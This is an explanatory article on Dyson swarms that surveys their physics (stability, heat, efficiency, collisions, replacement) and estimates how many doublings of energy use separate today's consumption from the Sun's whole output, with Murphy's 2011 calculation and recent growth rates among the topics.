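# Dyson swarms and the limits of exponential growth in solar-energy capture

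## What a Dyson swarm is

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting a star, enough to intercept much or most of its light. Nobody is close to building one. The idea comes from physics and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and it appears in discussions of long-run economic growth because the Sun is by far the largest source of power in the solar system. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and almost all of that light leaves the solar system without striking anything. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, less than one part in two billion, and human civilization runs on about 2 × 10^13 watts.

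### Power, growth and doubling

Energy is measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second, so a 2,000-watt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 360,000 joules. The figures above are all powers. The Sun will shine for billions of years, but it emits only 3.8 × 10^26 joules per second, so growing energy use reaches the limit on power long before the Sun runs out of fuel.

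A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. At a growth rate r per year, the quantity after t years is e^(rt) times its starting size. Setting that factor equal to 2 gives the doubling time:

t = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

Growth of 1% a year (r = 0.01) therefore means a doubling about every 69 years, 2% means 35 years, and 10% means 7. The formula assumes continuous compounding. If growth compounds once a year, the exact expression is ln 2 / ln(1 + r). The difference is tiny at 1%, but at 100% the doubling time is a full year instead of 0.69 years.

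Dyson's argument depends on how few doublings a very large increase requires. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings, so growth by a factor of a trillion (10^12), which is twelve orders of magnitude, takes only about 40 doublings.

### Dyson's argument of 1960

Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937) describes a galaxy in which "a gauze of light-traps" surrounds every solar system and puts the escaping sunlight to use. The physicist Freeman Dyson credited the novel with the original idea, according to the astronomer Jason Wright's review *Dyson Spheres* (2020). Dyson's own contribution, a short report in *Science* titled *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (June 1960), proposed a new way to look for alien civilizations.

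Dyson reasoned that industry develops very quickly on stellar timescales, so any civilization that astronomers detect has almost certainly existed for millions of years and has far outgrown ours. He took it as a reasonable working hypothesis that such a civilization would have expanded until it ran short of matter or energy, and he used our solar system to estimate those limits.

Dyson put the human energy supply in 1960 at a generous 10^13 watts and the Sun's output at 4 × 10^26 watts. He noted that population and industry could expand by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years if they grew by 1% a year. That expansion takes about 40 doublings of 69 years each, or roughly 2,800 years. The ratio between his two power figures is larger, at 4 × 10^13, but the extra factor of 40 adds fewer than 400 years.

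Dyson chose Jupiter as the source of matter. It has a mass of about 2 × 10^27 kilograms, and taking it apart and rearranging it would need about 10^37 joules, as much as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, the material would come to 200 grams per square centimetre, forming a layer two to three metres thick. Dyson thought this was enough for a comfortable habitat with all the machinery for using the sunlight that fell on it. A swarm that only collected power could be far thinner, and later proposals start with Mercury instead. Dyson was impressed that the growth period, mass, energy and thickness were all consistent in scale.

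The 800-year figure assumes that the builders already have the Sun's entire output available, which would be true only when construction is complete. Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, calls this a bootstrap problem and expects that construction would probably take much longer than a thousand years.

Dyson concluded that any intelligent species should, within a few thousand years of industrializing, occupy an "artificial biosphere" that completely surrounds its star. From outside, the star would be dark, but its energy would still escape as heat from a surface at 200 to 300 kelvin, which radiates mostly in the infrared at wavelengths around 10 microns. Earth's atmosphere is transparent between 8 and 12 microns, so telescopes on the ground could start looking for it.

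The weakest part of Dyson's argument is its assumption of steady growth for thirty centuries. He qualified this with the phrase "barring accidents" and added that he was describing what may have happened elsewhere, not predicting our own future. By 1966 he had weakened the claim further. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) quotes a passage in which he says that if a project is physically possible, one technological society in a million might feel driven to attempt it. That is enough to justify searching the sky, but not to forecast what any particular civilization, including ours, will do.

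Searches for the heat of Dyson swarms have found no convincing case. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) reports no detections in 129 nearby galaxies. The best-known candidates around individual stars are ten red dwarfs from Project Hephaistos, a survey of about five million stars. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope traced the excess infrared light of two of them to galaxies behind the stars (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026, *Project Hephaistos*). Background galaxies are now the leading explanation for all ten, according to the same project's paper on the candidates' nature (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026). Further observations are under way.

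### Swarm, shell and bubble

Dyson's report used the words "spherical shell", and many readers pictured a solid ball with a star inside it. When readers objected in letters to *Science*, he replied that he had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits around the star", and that a solid shell or ring would be "mechanically impossible". By then the solid image was already well established. The name "Dyson sphere", which appeared a few years later, is still used for both the swarm and the solid shell, and science fiction writers have mostly chosen the shell.

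A rigid shell fails for two reasons, both of which Wright works through. One is that nothing keeps it centred. If the Sun sits off-centre inside a uniform sphere, it pulls harder on each part of the near side, but more of the sphere lies on the far side, and the two effects cancel exactly. The pressure of sunlight also cancels. With no net force to re-centre it, a shell given a slight push would drift until it hit the Sun, unless engines held it in place.

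The other reason is that the shell would buckle. Solar gravity draws every part of it inward, and spin cannot hold it up, because the poles of a spinning sphere do not move. The material has to carry the load in compression, as a dome does. For a shell of density ρ and thickness d, at distance R from a star of mass M, the inward pressure is GMρd/R², where G is the gravitational constant. A thin sphere buckles at a pressure of roughly E(d/R)², where E is the stiffness of the material (its elastic modulus). The shell therefore survives only if

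E ≳ GMρ / d

The required stiffness does not depend on the distance R, so building the shell closer in or farther out does not help. A shell 10 metres thick with the density of water would need a stiffness of about 10^13 gigapascals, a billion times that of the strongest known material. Making the shell thicker and less dense does not solve the problem either. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a shell 100 kilometres thick with a tenth of the density of water would still need material thousands of times stiffer than any known. It would also have 1.4 times the mass of the Sun, so its own gravity would become the main force crushing it.

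The collectors in a Dyson swarm orbit the Sun separately, so none has to hold up its neighbours, and if one breaks the others keep working. Each collector is falling towards the Sun, but at Earth's distance it also moves sideways at about 30 kilometres per second, fast enough to keep missing it. Gravity bends the collector's path but puts almost no load on its structure. The builders can start with a single collector and add more. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) emphasises the feedback this allows, in which part of the power from the early collectors is used to make more.

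A swarm does not require a material that cannot exist, but keeping its collectors from colliding is a serious problem. Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane that passes through the Sun's centre, so two circular orbits of the same size but different tilt must cross. A dense swarm would have to spread its orbits over a range of distances, or steer. Carrigan also reports the objection that a spherical swarm might be unstable and collapse into a disc under its own gravity, and answers that the collectors could steer, perhaps with solar sails.

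The collectors in a "bubble" do not orbit the Sun. If a sheet is light enough, the pressure of sunlight balances gravity and the sheet hangs motionless above the Sun. Both forces weaken with the square of the distance, so a sheet that balances at one distance balances at every distance. For a sheet that absorbs all the light falling on it, the critical mass per unit area is L/(4πGcM), where L is the Sun's power output, M its mass, G the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. This is about 0.8 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth of the figure for ordinary office paper. The critical value for a perfect mirror is twice as high.

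A bubble is attractive because it needs little material. A complete one at Earth's distance would have a mass of about 2 × 10^20 kilograms, a ten-millionth of Jupiter's. But the 0.8 grams per square metre has to include the solar cells, the wiring, the steering and the equipment that transmits the power. Wright compares the thickness to that of the finest gold leaf and finds it hard to see what use such a thin sphere would be.

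### How much light must a swarm catch?

There is no agreed threshold for what counts as a Dyson sphere. Carrigan separates "pure" Dyson spheres, which hide their star completely, from "partial" ones, which do not. Wright applies the term to any artificial material around a star that gives off significant waste heat, whatever its shape or purpose. Curtis and colleagues use it more broadly, for any collection of technology around a star, including a satellite swarm.

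Wright's 2023 paper estimates that humanity has put very roughly 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into Earth orbit, and they block about 10^-19 of the Sun's light. Read literally, the broadest definition implies that the Sun already has a Dyson sphere. This does no harm in astronomy, where the aim is to avoid prejudging what aliens might build, but it makes the definition useless for asking how much power a swarm could supply. Requiring "significant" waste heat excludes today's satellites but ties the definition to what telescopes can detect. For instance, the models fitted to the Hephaistos stars had swarms covering about 6% to 17% of the star, a range that reflects the survey's methods as much as anything about swarms.

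Stating the fraction of the Sun's light that a swarm captures is more useful than setting an exact cut-off for what counts as a Dyson swarm, and the cut-off matters little for anything that grows by doubling. A swarm that captures half the light is one doubling short of complete. At 10% it is 3.3 doublings short, and at 1% it is 6.6. The panels now in orbit are more than sixty doublings short. Any swarm that captures at least a few percent is therefore in the last stage of the same process, and "partial swarm", with the percentage, is an adequate description.

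The astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued in 1985 that orbiting structures could block only about 1% of a star's light. Carrigan cites this argument and replies that it seems to overlook very thin collectors such as solar panels. Even if Papagiannis were right, a swarm around the Sun could capture up to 3.8 × 10^24 watts, which is about 190 billion times present human energy use and far more than a planet could supply.

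A Dyson swarm need not be planned or ever completed. Wright compares it to a forest, which shades more of the ground as it grows, without anyone planning the canopy.

### The Kardashev scale

Writers often describe a complete swarm as a sign of a "Type II civilization". The term comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 classified civilizations by how much power they use. A Type I civilization uses about as much as humanity did at the time, roughly 4 × 10^12 watts. A Type II civilization uses the entire output of its star, and a Type III civilization uses that of its galaxy.

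The version now in common use is different. In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan proposed spacing the types evenly, ten orders of magnitude apart, and allowing values in between. With P as the power in watts, the rating is

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

so that Type 1 falls at 10^16 watts, Type 2 at 10^26 and Type 3 at 10^36. The change moved the first rung up by more than three orders of magnitude. Humanity was a Type I civilization by definition in 1964, and by Sagan's formula it has still not reached Type 1. Popular accounts add a further variation when they define Type 1 as using all the sunlight that reaches the home planet, which for Earth is 17 times Sagan's figure.

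| | Power (watts) | K |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels in Earth orbit | 3 × 10^7 | 0.14 |
| Human energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 0.73 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 1.12 |
| Swarm catching 1% of the Sun's light | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.86 |
| Complete swarm | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2.06 |

Because the scale is logarithmic, each increase of 0.1 in K means ten times as much power. Sagan's round number for Type 2 is below the Sun's output, so a swarm would reach Type 2 by capturing only about a quarter of the Sun's light.

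## How much useful power a swarm could deliver

A complete swarm intercepts 3.8 × 10^26 watts, whatever its distance from the Sun. Sunlight spreads over a larger sphere as it travels outward, so the power crossing each square metre falls with the square of the distance:

S = L / (4πR²)

Here L is the solar luminosity and R is the distance from the Sun. The intensity of sunlight, S, is about 1,361 watts per square metre at Earth's orbit and about 9,100 at Mercury's average distance. The area to be covered shrinks closer to the Sun, from 2.8 × 10^23 square metres for a sphere at Earth's distance to 4.2 × 10^22, less than a sixth as much, at Mercury's. At either distance, S multiplied by the area equals L.

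Moving the collectors inward therefore saves material but does not raise the total. It also makes them hotter, which reduces the share of the light they can convert.

### Gaps and shading

Collectors on independent orbits sometimes pass in front of one another and sometimes leave gaps. In his 2023 paper, Wright estimates the loss for orbits that avoid collisions but are otherwise random. If τ is the total area of the collectors divided by the area of the sphere they occupy, the fraction of light they catch is

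1 − e^(−τ)

because each new collector adds only the light that the others have let through. Enough collectors to cover the sphere exactly once catch 63% of the light. Twice as many catch 86%, and three times as many catch 95%. Steering could reduce the overlap, but the manoeuvres become more elaborate as the swarm fills up.

If a swarm has a fixed total area of randomly placed collectors, moving them closer to the Sun reduces the gaps between them but makes them shade one another more. Wright finds that the best distance for most kinds of work is about 40% of the radius at which the same collectors would form a single unbroken shell. At that distance, a line from the Sun would cross several collectors on average. When material is scarce, stronger sunlight matters more than efficiency, so collectors should be as close to the Sun as they can survive.

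### Converting light into electricity

Thermodynamics limits conversion for any design of collector. Sunlight carries entropy, a measure of how disordered its energy is, and no machine can destroy entropy. A collector has to get rid of it by giving off heat. Cold heat carries more entropy per joule than hot heat, so a cold collector can dispose of the entropy cheaply and keep more of the energy for useful work. The usual expression for the largest fraction it can keep is the Landsberg limit:

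1 − (4/3)(T/Ts) + (1/3)(T/Ts)^4

T is the temperature of the collector, and Ts is the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,770 kelvin. For a collector at 300 kelvin, T/Ts is 0.052. The middle term is then 0.069, the last term is negligible, and the limit is about 93%.

Wright argues that this formula does not quite fit a swarm. It applies to a collector that receives light from every direction and can pass heat to its surroundings. A collector in space receives sunlight from only a small part of the sky and can lose heat only by radiating it. For such a collector, Wright obtains the Carnot efficiency, the classical limit for heat engines, which is 1 − T/Ts, or 95% at 300 kelvin. The two formulas differ by less than two percentage points, and real solar cells are much further below both limits.

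Wright estimates that solar panels now in orbit are about 20% efficient. A cell made from a single semiconductor cannot convert much more than a third of ordinary sunlight, because photons below a threshold energy pass through it and photons above the threshold lose their excess energy as heat. Stacking two materials with different thresholds recovers some of this loss, and by 2025 the best silicon-based tandem cells had reached almost 35% in the laboratory. Small cells can thus already achieve the one-third efficiency that swarm calculations often assume. It is much less certain whether collectors made in space by the trillion could maintain that efficiency through decades of radiation.

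Other devices might do better. Toberer, Steiner and Ferguson calculated the efficiency limit for a converter in which a hot absorber drives one semiconductor cell to emit light, and a second cell turns that light into electricity. The limit is 85% in fully concentrated sunlight but only 45% in ordinary sunlight. Concentration helps because a hot surface radiates in all directions, while unconcentrated sunlight reaches it from only a tiny part of the sky. Mirrors can prevent most of the resulting loss, so a very efficient swarm would probably consist largely of mirrors.

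### Sending the power elsewhere

Machines mounted on the collectors can use the electricity where it is made, with almost no transmission loss. Power for a planet or a distant factory has to travel as a beam of light or microwaves. The beam spreads as it travels, but in principle a transmitter a few hundred metres across could focus near-infrared light onto a receiver one kilometre wide as far away as Earth is from the Sun.

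The conversions at each end lose more power. Soref (2024), in *Directed High energy Infrared Laser Beams*, simulated a silicon panel lit by a laser several kilometres away. With the panel at 550 kelvin, 20 kilowatts of light produced 3 kilowatts of electricity, an efficiency of 15% before counting losses in the laser itself. That figure is pessimistic for a swarm, because silicon absorbs light at the laser's wavelength only weakly and works badly when hot. A receiver designed for its beam should do considerably better.

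### Why the captured energy leaves as heat

A swarm cannot keep the energy it captures. A complete swarm with the whole mass of Mercury, 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms, would absorb more than 1,000 watts per kilogram. If it radiated nothing, it would warm by about one degree every second, and a lighter swarm would warm faster.

Each watt of sunlight that runs a machine on the swarm becomes a watt of waste heat, which the swarm must radiate into space. Motors lose their energy to friction, and computers turn their electricity into heat. The exceptions are energy that the swarm beams away or stores, for instance in fuel, but long-term storage can take only a tiny share of such a large flow.

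The temperature of a complete shell follows from this balance. A warm surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. Heat that the shell radiates inward lands mostly on other parts of the shell, so only the outer surface cools it. That surface must get rid of everything the Sun supplies:

4πR²σT⁴ = L, so T = (S/σ)^(1/4)

At Earth's distance from the Sun, S is 1,361 watts per square metre, so T is about 394 kelvin (121 °C). At Mercury's distance, T is about 633 kelvin. Collectors in a sparse swarm run cooler because they can radiate from both faces into open space. A lone flat collector at Earth's distance would settle at about 331 kelvin.

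Ordinary solar cells work poorly at these temperatures. Silicon loses roughly 0.4% of its output for each degree of warming, so a silicon cell at 394 kelvin would produce over a third less than its rating at room temperature. The radiating area a shell needs is proportional to 1/T⁴, so a cooler shell must be larger. Lowering its temperature from 394 to 300 kelvin takes three times the area, which puts the shell 1.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. Dyson's shell, at twice Earth's distance, would be at about 278 kelvin, within the range of 200 to 300 kelvin that he gave.

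### Swarms as engines and computers

Wright's analysis shows how little a builder gains from a larger, colder swarm. For a complete shell whose machines use the power on the spot, the Carnot limit becomes

1 − √(R☉/R)

where R☉ is the radius of the Sun. Wright quotes about 95% at Earth's distance, but that figure assumes a temperature of 300 kelvin. At the 394 kelvin that his own energy balance requires, the limit is 93%. Halving the remaining 7% would take sixteen times the area, and so about sixteen times the mass. He concludes that builders would probably accept a fairly hot swarm, with an efficiency of some tens of percent.

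He also considers engines that must absorb light as heat before turning it into work. Heat flows at a useful rate only across a temperature difference, which lowers the efficiency to 1 − √(T/Ts) in a standard idealised model of an engine run for maximum power. At 394 kelvin that is about 74%. A swarm that sent its work away, for instance as a radio beam, would have less heat to radiate, so it would run colder. At Earth's distance, the ideal version would run at about 161 kelvin with an efficiency of 97%.

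The waste heat from one shell can power another shell farther out. The computer scientist Robert Bradbury proposed a set of nested computing shells that would work this way and called it a "Matrioshka brain", after the Russian dolls. Wright finds that the inner shells add no computing capacity if the computers run at the minimum energy that physics allows for each operation. That minimum is proportional to temperature, so a joule can power more operations in a colder shell, and the outermost shell alone could perform as many operations as the whole set. If the engines are less than ideal, adding inner shells reduces the total.

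Nesting does help with most other activities, and with computers far less efficient than the minimum. The same joule can run a machine in a hot shell, leave as heat, and do more work in a cooler shell. Wright calculates that five ideal shells, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvin, could do work at 3.56 times the solar luminosity. This total doesn't violate conservation of energy, because it counts each joule every time it does useful work. But the 10-kelvin shell would have to be more than 1,500 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. The two hottest shells would fit within about twice Earth's distance from the Sun and would reach 1.5 times the solar luminosity. Nesting might therefore increase the useful work done in the inner solar system by about half, if the engines were close to ideal.

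### A swarm of silicon cells, and its effect on Earth

*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for a swarm of ordinary solar cells. Peters calculates that silicon cells need a black coating to shed enough heat, and he places a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, where even a complete shell would be at only about 270 kelvin. The swarm would use 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon and produce 1.56 × 10^25 watts of electricity, 4% of the Sun's output. According to pv magazine, it would cover 22% of the sphere at that distance. Dividing 4% by 22% gives an overall efficiency of about 18%, close to that of panels already in orbit.

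The design needs a lot of silicon because it uses a layer 0.2 millimetres thick, which is typical of solar cells on Earth and comes to about 0.46 kilograms per square metre of collecting area. The total is about 40% of Mercury's mass, and only part of Mercury is silicon. The same panels would cover a complete sphere at Earth's distance, but they would be much too hot there. Thin films or mirrors would need far less material, so the 4% reflects the choice of technology and is not a limit on swarms in general.

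Peters chose an orbit beyond Earth's partly to protect life on Earth. A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would radiate the Sun's full power outward as infrared, but it would block the visible light that photosynthesis needs. A partial swarm could avoid this if collectors turned edge-on whenever they passed between the Sun and Earth. The swarm would lose very little power this way, because Earth intercepts so little of the Sun's light.

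A swarm outside Earth's orbit would not block the planet's sunlight, but it would radiate heat inward. Business Today's *Kardashev’s Curse?* reports Peters's result that a complete swarm near Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 kelvin, enough to vaporize the oceans. News reports differ on where that swarm would be. The figure is plausible for a swarm just beyond Earth, because the planet would be inside a closed cavity with walls at almost 394 kelvin and could not cool below that temperature. Peters finds that his partial swarm would warm Earth by less than 3 kelvin. That is still comparable to severe climate change, and he expects such a project would need a way to control the planet's temperature.

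### Collisions

Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated how long a swarm would last if nobody looked after it. For a thick swarm of randomly tilted orbits, the average time before a collector suffers a collision is roughly

P / (2πF)

where P is the orbital period and F is the fraction of the star's light that the swarm blocks. For a complete swarm at Earth's distance this is 0.16 years, or about two months. If the swarm blocked only 1% of the light, the time would be about 16 years.

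In Lacki's simulations, the whole swarm is destroyed even faster, in 0.0063 years, or just over two days. This can be shorter than the average time between collisions because, with so many collectors, some collide almost immediately and their debris strikes the rest. Collectors would collide at around 30 kilometres per second, while an object about as strong as a present-day satellite breaks up at roughly 0.3 kilometres per second. The earliest fragments are too small to destroy a collector, but they blast out craters, and some of the pieces from the craters are large enough to shatter another collector. The model treats the swarm as a uniform box of identical objects and ignores the energy lost in each impact, so the two-day figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

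Careful arrangement delays destructive collisions. Lacki's best design is a series of circular belts whose tilt changes gradually with distance from the Sun, so that neighbouring collectors move in nearly the same direction. But the planets' gravity slowly distorts the orbits, and at Earth's distance, collisions become destructive once orbits depart from a circle by about 1%. He estimates that Jupiter would wreck an unattended swarm there within a few hundred thousand years.

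Lacki assumed no maintenance because he wanted to know whether astronomers might find swarms that had outlived their builders. He also discusses a working power station, which would have guidance and repair. Correcting a 1% distortion of a collector's orbit requires changing its speed by about 0.3 kilometres per second. The pressure of sunlight alone can change the speed of a heavy collector of 1,000 kilograms per square metre by about 0.14 kilometres per second every thousand years, and that of a lighter one by proportionally more. The planets take tens of thousands of years to distort the orbits significantly, so a maintained swarm could hold its orbits without propellant.

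The main danger to a maintained swarm is a failure of control. If guidance failed throughout a complete, randomly arranged swarm, the operators would have days to restore it. A single dead collector would be less urgent because its neighbours could steer around it, but the operators would still have to remove it. A swarm that caught a few percent of the light would allow much more time for repairs, which is a reason to stop well short of completion or to leave wide gaps between the belts.

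### Stability without steering

McInnes (2025), in *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, found an exception to the rule that a rigid shell drifts into its star. A shell around the smaller of two orbiting bodies can be stable if that body has less than a ninth of their combined mass. A shell around the larger body is always unstable, and the Sun is far heavier than any of its planets, so the exception does not help a shell around the Sun. McInnes also estimates that a shell at Earth's distance from the Sun would need a material about seven times as strong for its weight as graphene. This estimate does not allow for buckling, which he speculates built-in sensors and actuators could suppress.

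A later paper, *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026), is more relevant to swarms. It covers sheets that the pressure of sunlight holds motionless against the Sun's gravity. If the sheets are sparse, nothing returns a displaced sheet to its place. In a dense cloud, the sheets shade one another, so the pressure of sunlight falls off faster with distance than gravity does. A sheet that drifts outward therefore falls back, and one that drifts inward is pushed back out. The cloud's own gravity also helps hold it together. The cloud could survive the slow brightening of the Sun by expanding a little, whereas Lacki estimates the same brightening would clear away a sparse set of hovering sheets in about 100,000 years.

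McInnes also suggests a way to reduce collisions between orbiting collectors. The pressure of sunlight can hold a very light collector in an orbit whose plane lies above or below the Sun's centre. Builders could stack such orbits in parallel so that they do not cross. The analysis mostly uses perfect mirrors, which collect no power, and a collector that absorbs light gets only about half the push. Stability without steering is therefore possible in principle, but only for collectors too light to carry much useful equipment.

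### Replacement and net power

Even a well-guided swarm wears out, and making new collectors uses some of its output. Suppose that a collector delivers P watts, lasts for a time t, and takes an amount of energy E to build and put in place. Its energy payback time, the time it must run to repay that energy, is E/P. Over its life the collector produces Pt, so the share of its output that pays for its replacement is

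E / (Pt) = payback time / lifetime

A swarm of constant size, with collectors of all ages, uses the same share of its output every year to replace old collectors. If a collector takes 1 year to produce the energy needed to build its replacement and lasts 30 years, replacement uses about 3% of the swarm's output. If it takes 2 years and lasts 20, replacement uses 10%. If it takes as long as the collector lasts, no output is left for other uses.

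A collector's lifetime must account for collisions as well as wear. The two loss rates add, so collectors that would wear out after 30 years and suffer a fatal collision once a century on average last about 23 years. In an unguided complete swarm at Earth's distance, a collector would have less than two months to generate the energy used to build it. A dense swarm therefore needs guidance to deliver any net power.

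The table combines the losses for a complete swarm in three cases. In the pessimistic case, the swarm uses present-day cells and sends all its power through receivers like the one Soref simulated. In the middle case, it uses cells that are one-third efficient and consumes the power where it is generated. The upper case is the thermodynamic limit for a single layer at Earth's distance from the Sun.

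| | Pessimistic | Middle | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light caught | 63% | 86% | 100% |
| Converted to electricity | 20% | 33% | 93% |
| Left after transmission | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Left after replacement | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Net share of the Sun's output | 1.7% | 28% | 93% |
| Net useful power (watts) | 6 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 |

The middle case, about 10^26 watts, is the most reasonable single estimate, because a civilization with a swarm would probably put its machines where the power is. That is five trillion times present human energy use, and even the pessimistic case gives around 300 billion times. The highest estimate is about 55 times the lowest, a difference of less than six doublings.

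## How many doublings separate today's energy use from the Sun's whole output

To count the doublings between present energy use and a ceiling (the largest power a given source can supply), divide one by the other and take the logarithm to base 2:

n = log₂(ceiling / present use)

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the world's primary energy consumption in 2022 at 1.8 × 10^5 terawatt-hours. Primary energy counts fuel before power stations and engines convert it. This consumption averages about 2 × 10^13 watts, or 20 terawatts (TW), over the year. The sunlight reaching Earth is 8,500 times that rate, or about 13 doublings. The Sun's whole output is 1.9 × 10^13 times the 2022 rate, or about 44 doublings.

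The world used about 6,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 1800. By 2022, annual use had grown thirtyfold, which is just under five doublings in 222 years. Matching the Sun's output would take about nine times as many further doublings.

### From doublings to years

Multiplying the number of doublings, n, by the doubling time gives the time needed to reach each level of energy use. The table assumes continuous compounding, as the doubling-time formula does, and starts from 2 × 10^13 watts. Its first row is a limit on heat, because waste heat from energy use on Earth would become a problem well before that use matched the incoming sunlight.

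| Ceiling | Watts | Doublings | Years at 1% | Years at 2.3% | Years at 10% | Years, doubling annually | Years, doubling monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^15 | 5.9 | 410 | 180 | 41 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 13.1 | 900 | 390 | 90 | 13 | 1.1 |
| 1% of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10^24 | 37.5 | 2,600 | 1,130 | 260 | 37 | 3.1 |
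| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 44.1 | 3,060 | 1,330 | 306 | 44 | 3.7 |

The last two columns are only arithmetic. World energy use has never doubled in a year, let alone a month. Whether a swarm's output could double that fast depends on how quickly its collectors can supply the energy to build more collectors.

The number of doublings changes little with the inputs. If the estimate of the Sun's usable output is ten times too high, perhaps because the collectors are inefficient, the count falls by only 3.3. The pessimistic swarm described earlier is 38 doublings from present use, the middle case is 42, and the thermodynamic limit is 44. To halve the count, the estimate would have to be four million times too high.

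Halving the growth rate doubles every waiting time in the table. Balbi and Lingam make the same point about their own model, in which time varies with the logarithm of the power but inversely with the growth rate. We can therefore be confident about the 44 doublings, but much less so about when they would be complete.

### Murphy's calculation of 2011

The physicist Tom Murphy published the best-known version of this calculation in July 2011, in *Galactic-Scale Energy*, a post on his blog Do the Math. US energy use had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650, but he lowered the rate to 2.3% because that gives a convenient factor of ten every century. He started from world energy use of 12 TW.

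Murphy first asked how long solar power on the ground could meet growing energy demand. Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, and land covers 28% of the surface. Covering all land with 20%-efficient panels would supply about 7,000 TW, some 600 times his starting figure, but leave nowhere to grow food. If demand grew 2.3% a year, it would reach that level in 275 years.

He then relaxed the assumptions one at a time. Raising the efficiency from 20% to a physically impossible 100% adds 70 years. Covering the oceans adds another 55, which brings the total to 400. Capturing the 30% of sunlight that Earth reflects adds only 16 more. Each step would be an enormous undertaking, but adds less than a century because demand keeps multiplying.

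Perfect collectors surrounding the Sun could support 2.3% annual growth in energy use, starting from 12 TW, for about 1,350 years. The Sun's output is 3.2 × 10^13 times 12 TW, a difference of 13.5 orders of magnitude, and each order of magnitude takes a century. Starting from today's 20 TW shortens the total by 22 years. If growth also continues at the historical rate of 2.9%, the total falls to about 1,070 years.

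A better energy source does not avoid the problem. Murphy points out that any source, including fusion, would have to produce more power than the Sun within 1,400 years. If people released that much power on Earth, the planet's surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's because it has far less area to radiate from. The Sun's radius is 109 times Earth's, so Earth's surface would be at about 60,000 kelvin.

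### Energy growth has slowed

There is little reason to expect energy use to grow by 2.3% a year for a thousand years, and recent growth has been slower. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported that world energy demand grew by an average of 1.3% a year between 2013 and 2023, and by 2.2% in 2024. US energy use, on which Murphy based his argument, has been roughly flat since about 2000.

In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, whom Balbi and Lingam quote, warned that human heat production would rival the energy arriving from the Sun in less than two hundred years. That implies growth of nearly 5% a year, close to the actual rate in the 1960s. At the slower rate of 2% a year, starting from today's level, reaching that point would take more than four centuries.

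Even the long-run average growth rate of energy use is lower than is often said. Balbi and Lingam's figures for 1800 and 2022 give an average of 1.5% a year, although they describe growth over the industrial era as about 2%. If energy use kept growing at 1.3% a year, as it did in the decade to 2023, it would equal the Sun's output in about 2,350 years.

All of these rates are constant. If the rate itself keeps falling, energy use may never get near the ceiling. Suppose that growth starts at r₀ and declines exponentially, by a proportion k each year. Total growth over all future time is then finite:

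final use / present use = e^(r₀/k)

With r₀ at 2% and k at 1%, energy use levels off at 7.4 times today's level, which is less than three doublings. Energy use that starts growing at 2% a year would reach the Sun's output only if the growth rate took more than a thousand years to halve. Judging by past experience, that seems very unlikely without a new driver of growth.

Data centres are not yet such a driver. *SpaceX wants to power AI with sunlight from orbit* (Ya Libnan, 2026) quotes IEA estimates that they used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and could use about 950 by 2030. The increase is less than 1% of world energy use, even counting the heat lost in power stations.

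Given the slowdown, Murphy's calculation fails as a forecast, but he meant it to show that continued growth leads to an absurdity. He called its assumptions "deeply flawed" and expected growth to ease as population levelled off. Someone who replies that growth will slow down has accepted his conclusion about energy, though not necessarily his separate inference that economic growth must end. The slowdown does undermine any suggestion that ordinary economic growth will carry humanity to a Dyson swarm on a predictable schedule.

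### The limit on Earth comes first

Waste heat from fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion adds to the heat Earth receives from the Sun. So does power beamed from space, because the light or microwaves would otherwise have missed Earth.

The warming follows from the same heat balance that sets the temperature of a swarm. If waste heat equals a fraction f of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and the average surface temperature is T₀, about 288 kelvin, then Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming reduces to

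ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + f)^(1/4) − 1]

If energy use reached 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs (f = 0.01), the waste heat would warm the planet by 0.7 kelvin (ΔT). Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts, so energy use would be 1.2 × 10^15 watts, 60 times the present figure. Growing at 2.3% a year, it would reach that level in about 180 years.

The true warming would probably be greater. The formula holds the atmosphere and the planet's reflectivity fixed, and Balbi and Lingam regard its results as underestimates. When they compared it with climate simulations of waste heat in the continental United States and western Europe, the formula gave 0.36 kelvin and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 kelvin. Scaling 0.7 kelvin by the same ratio gives about 1 kelvin.

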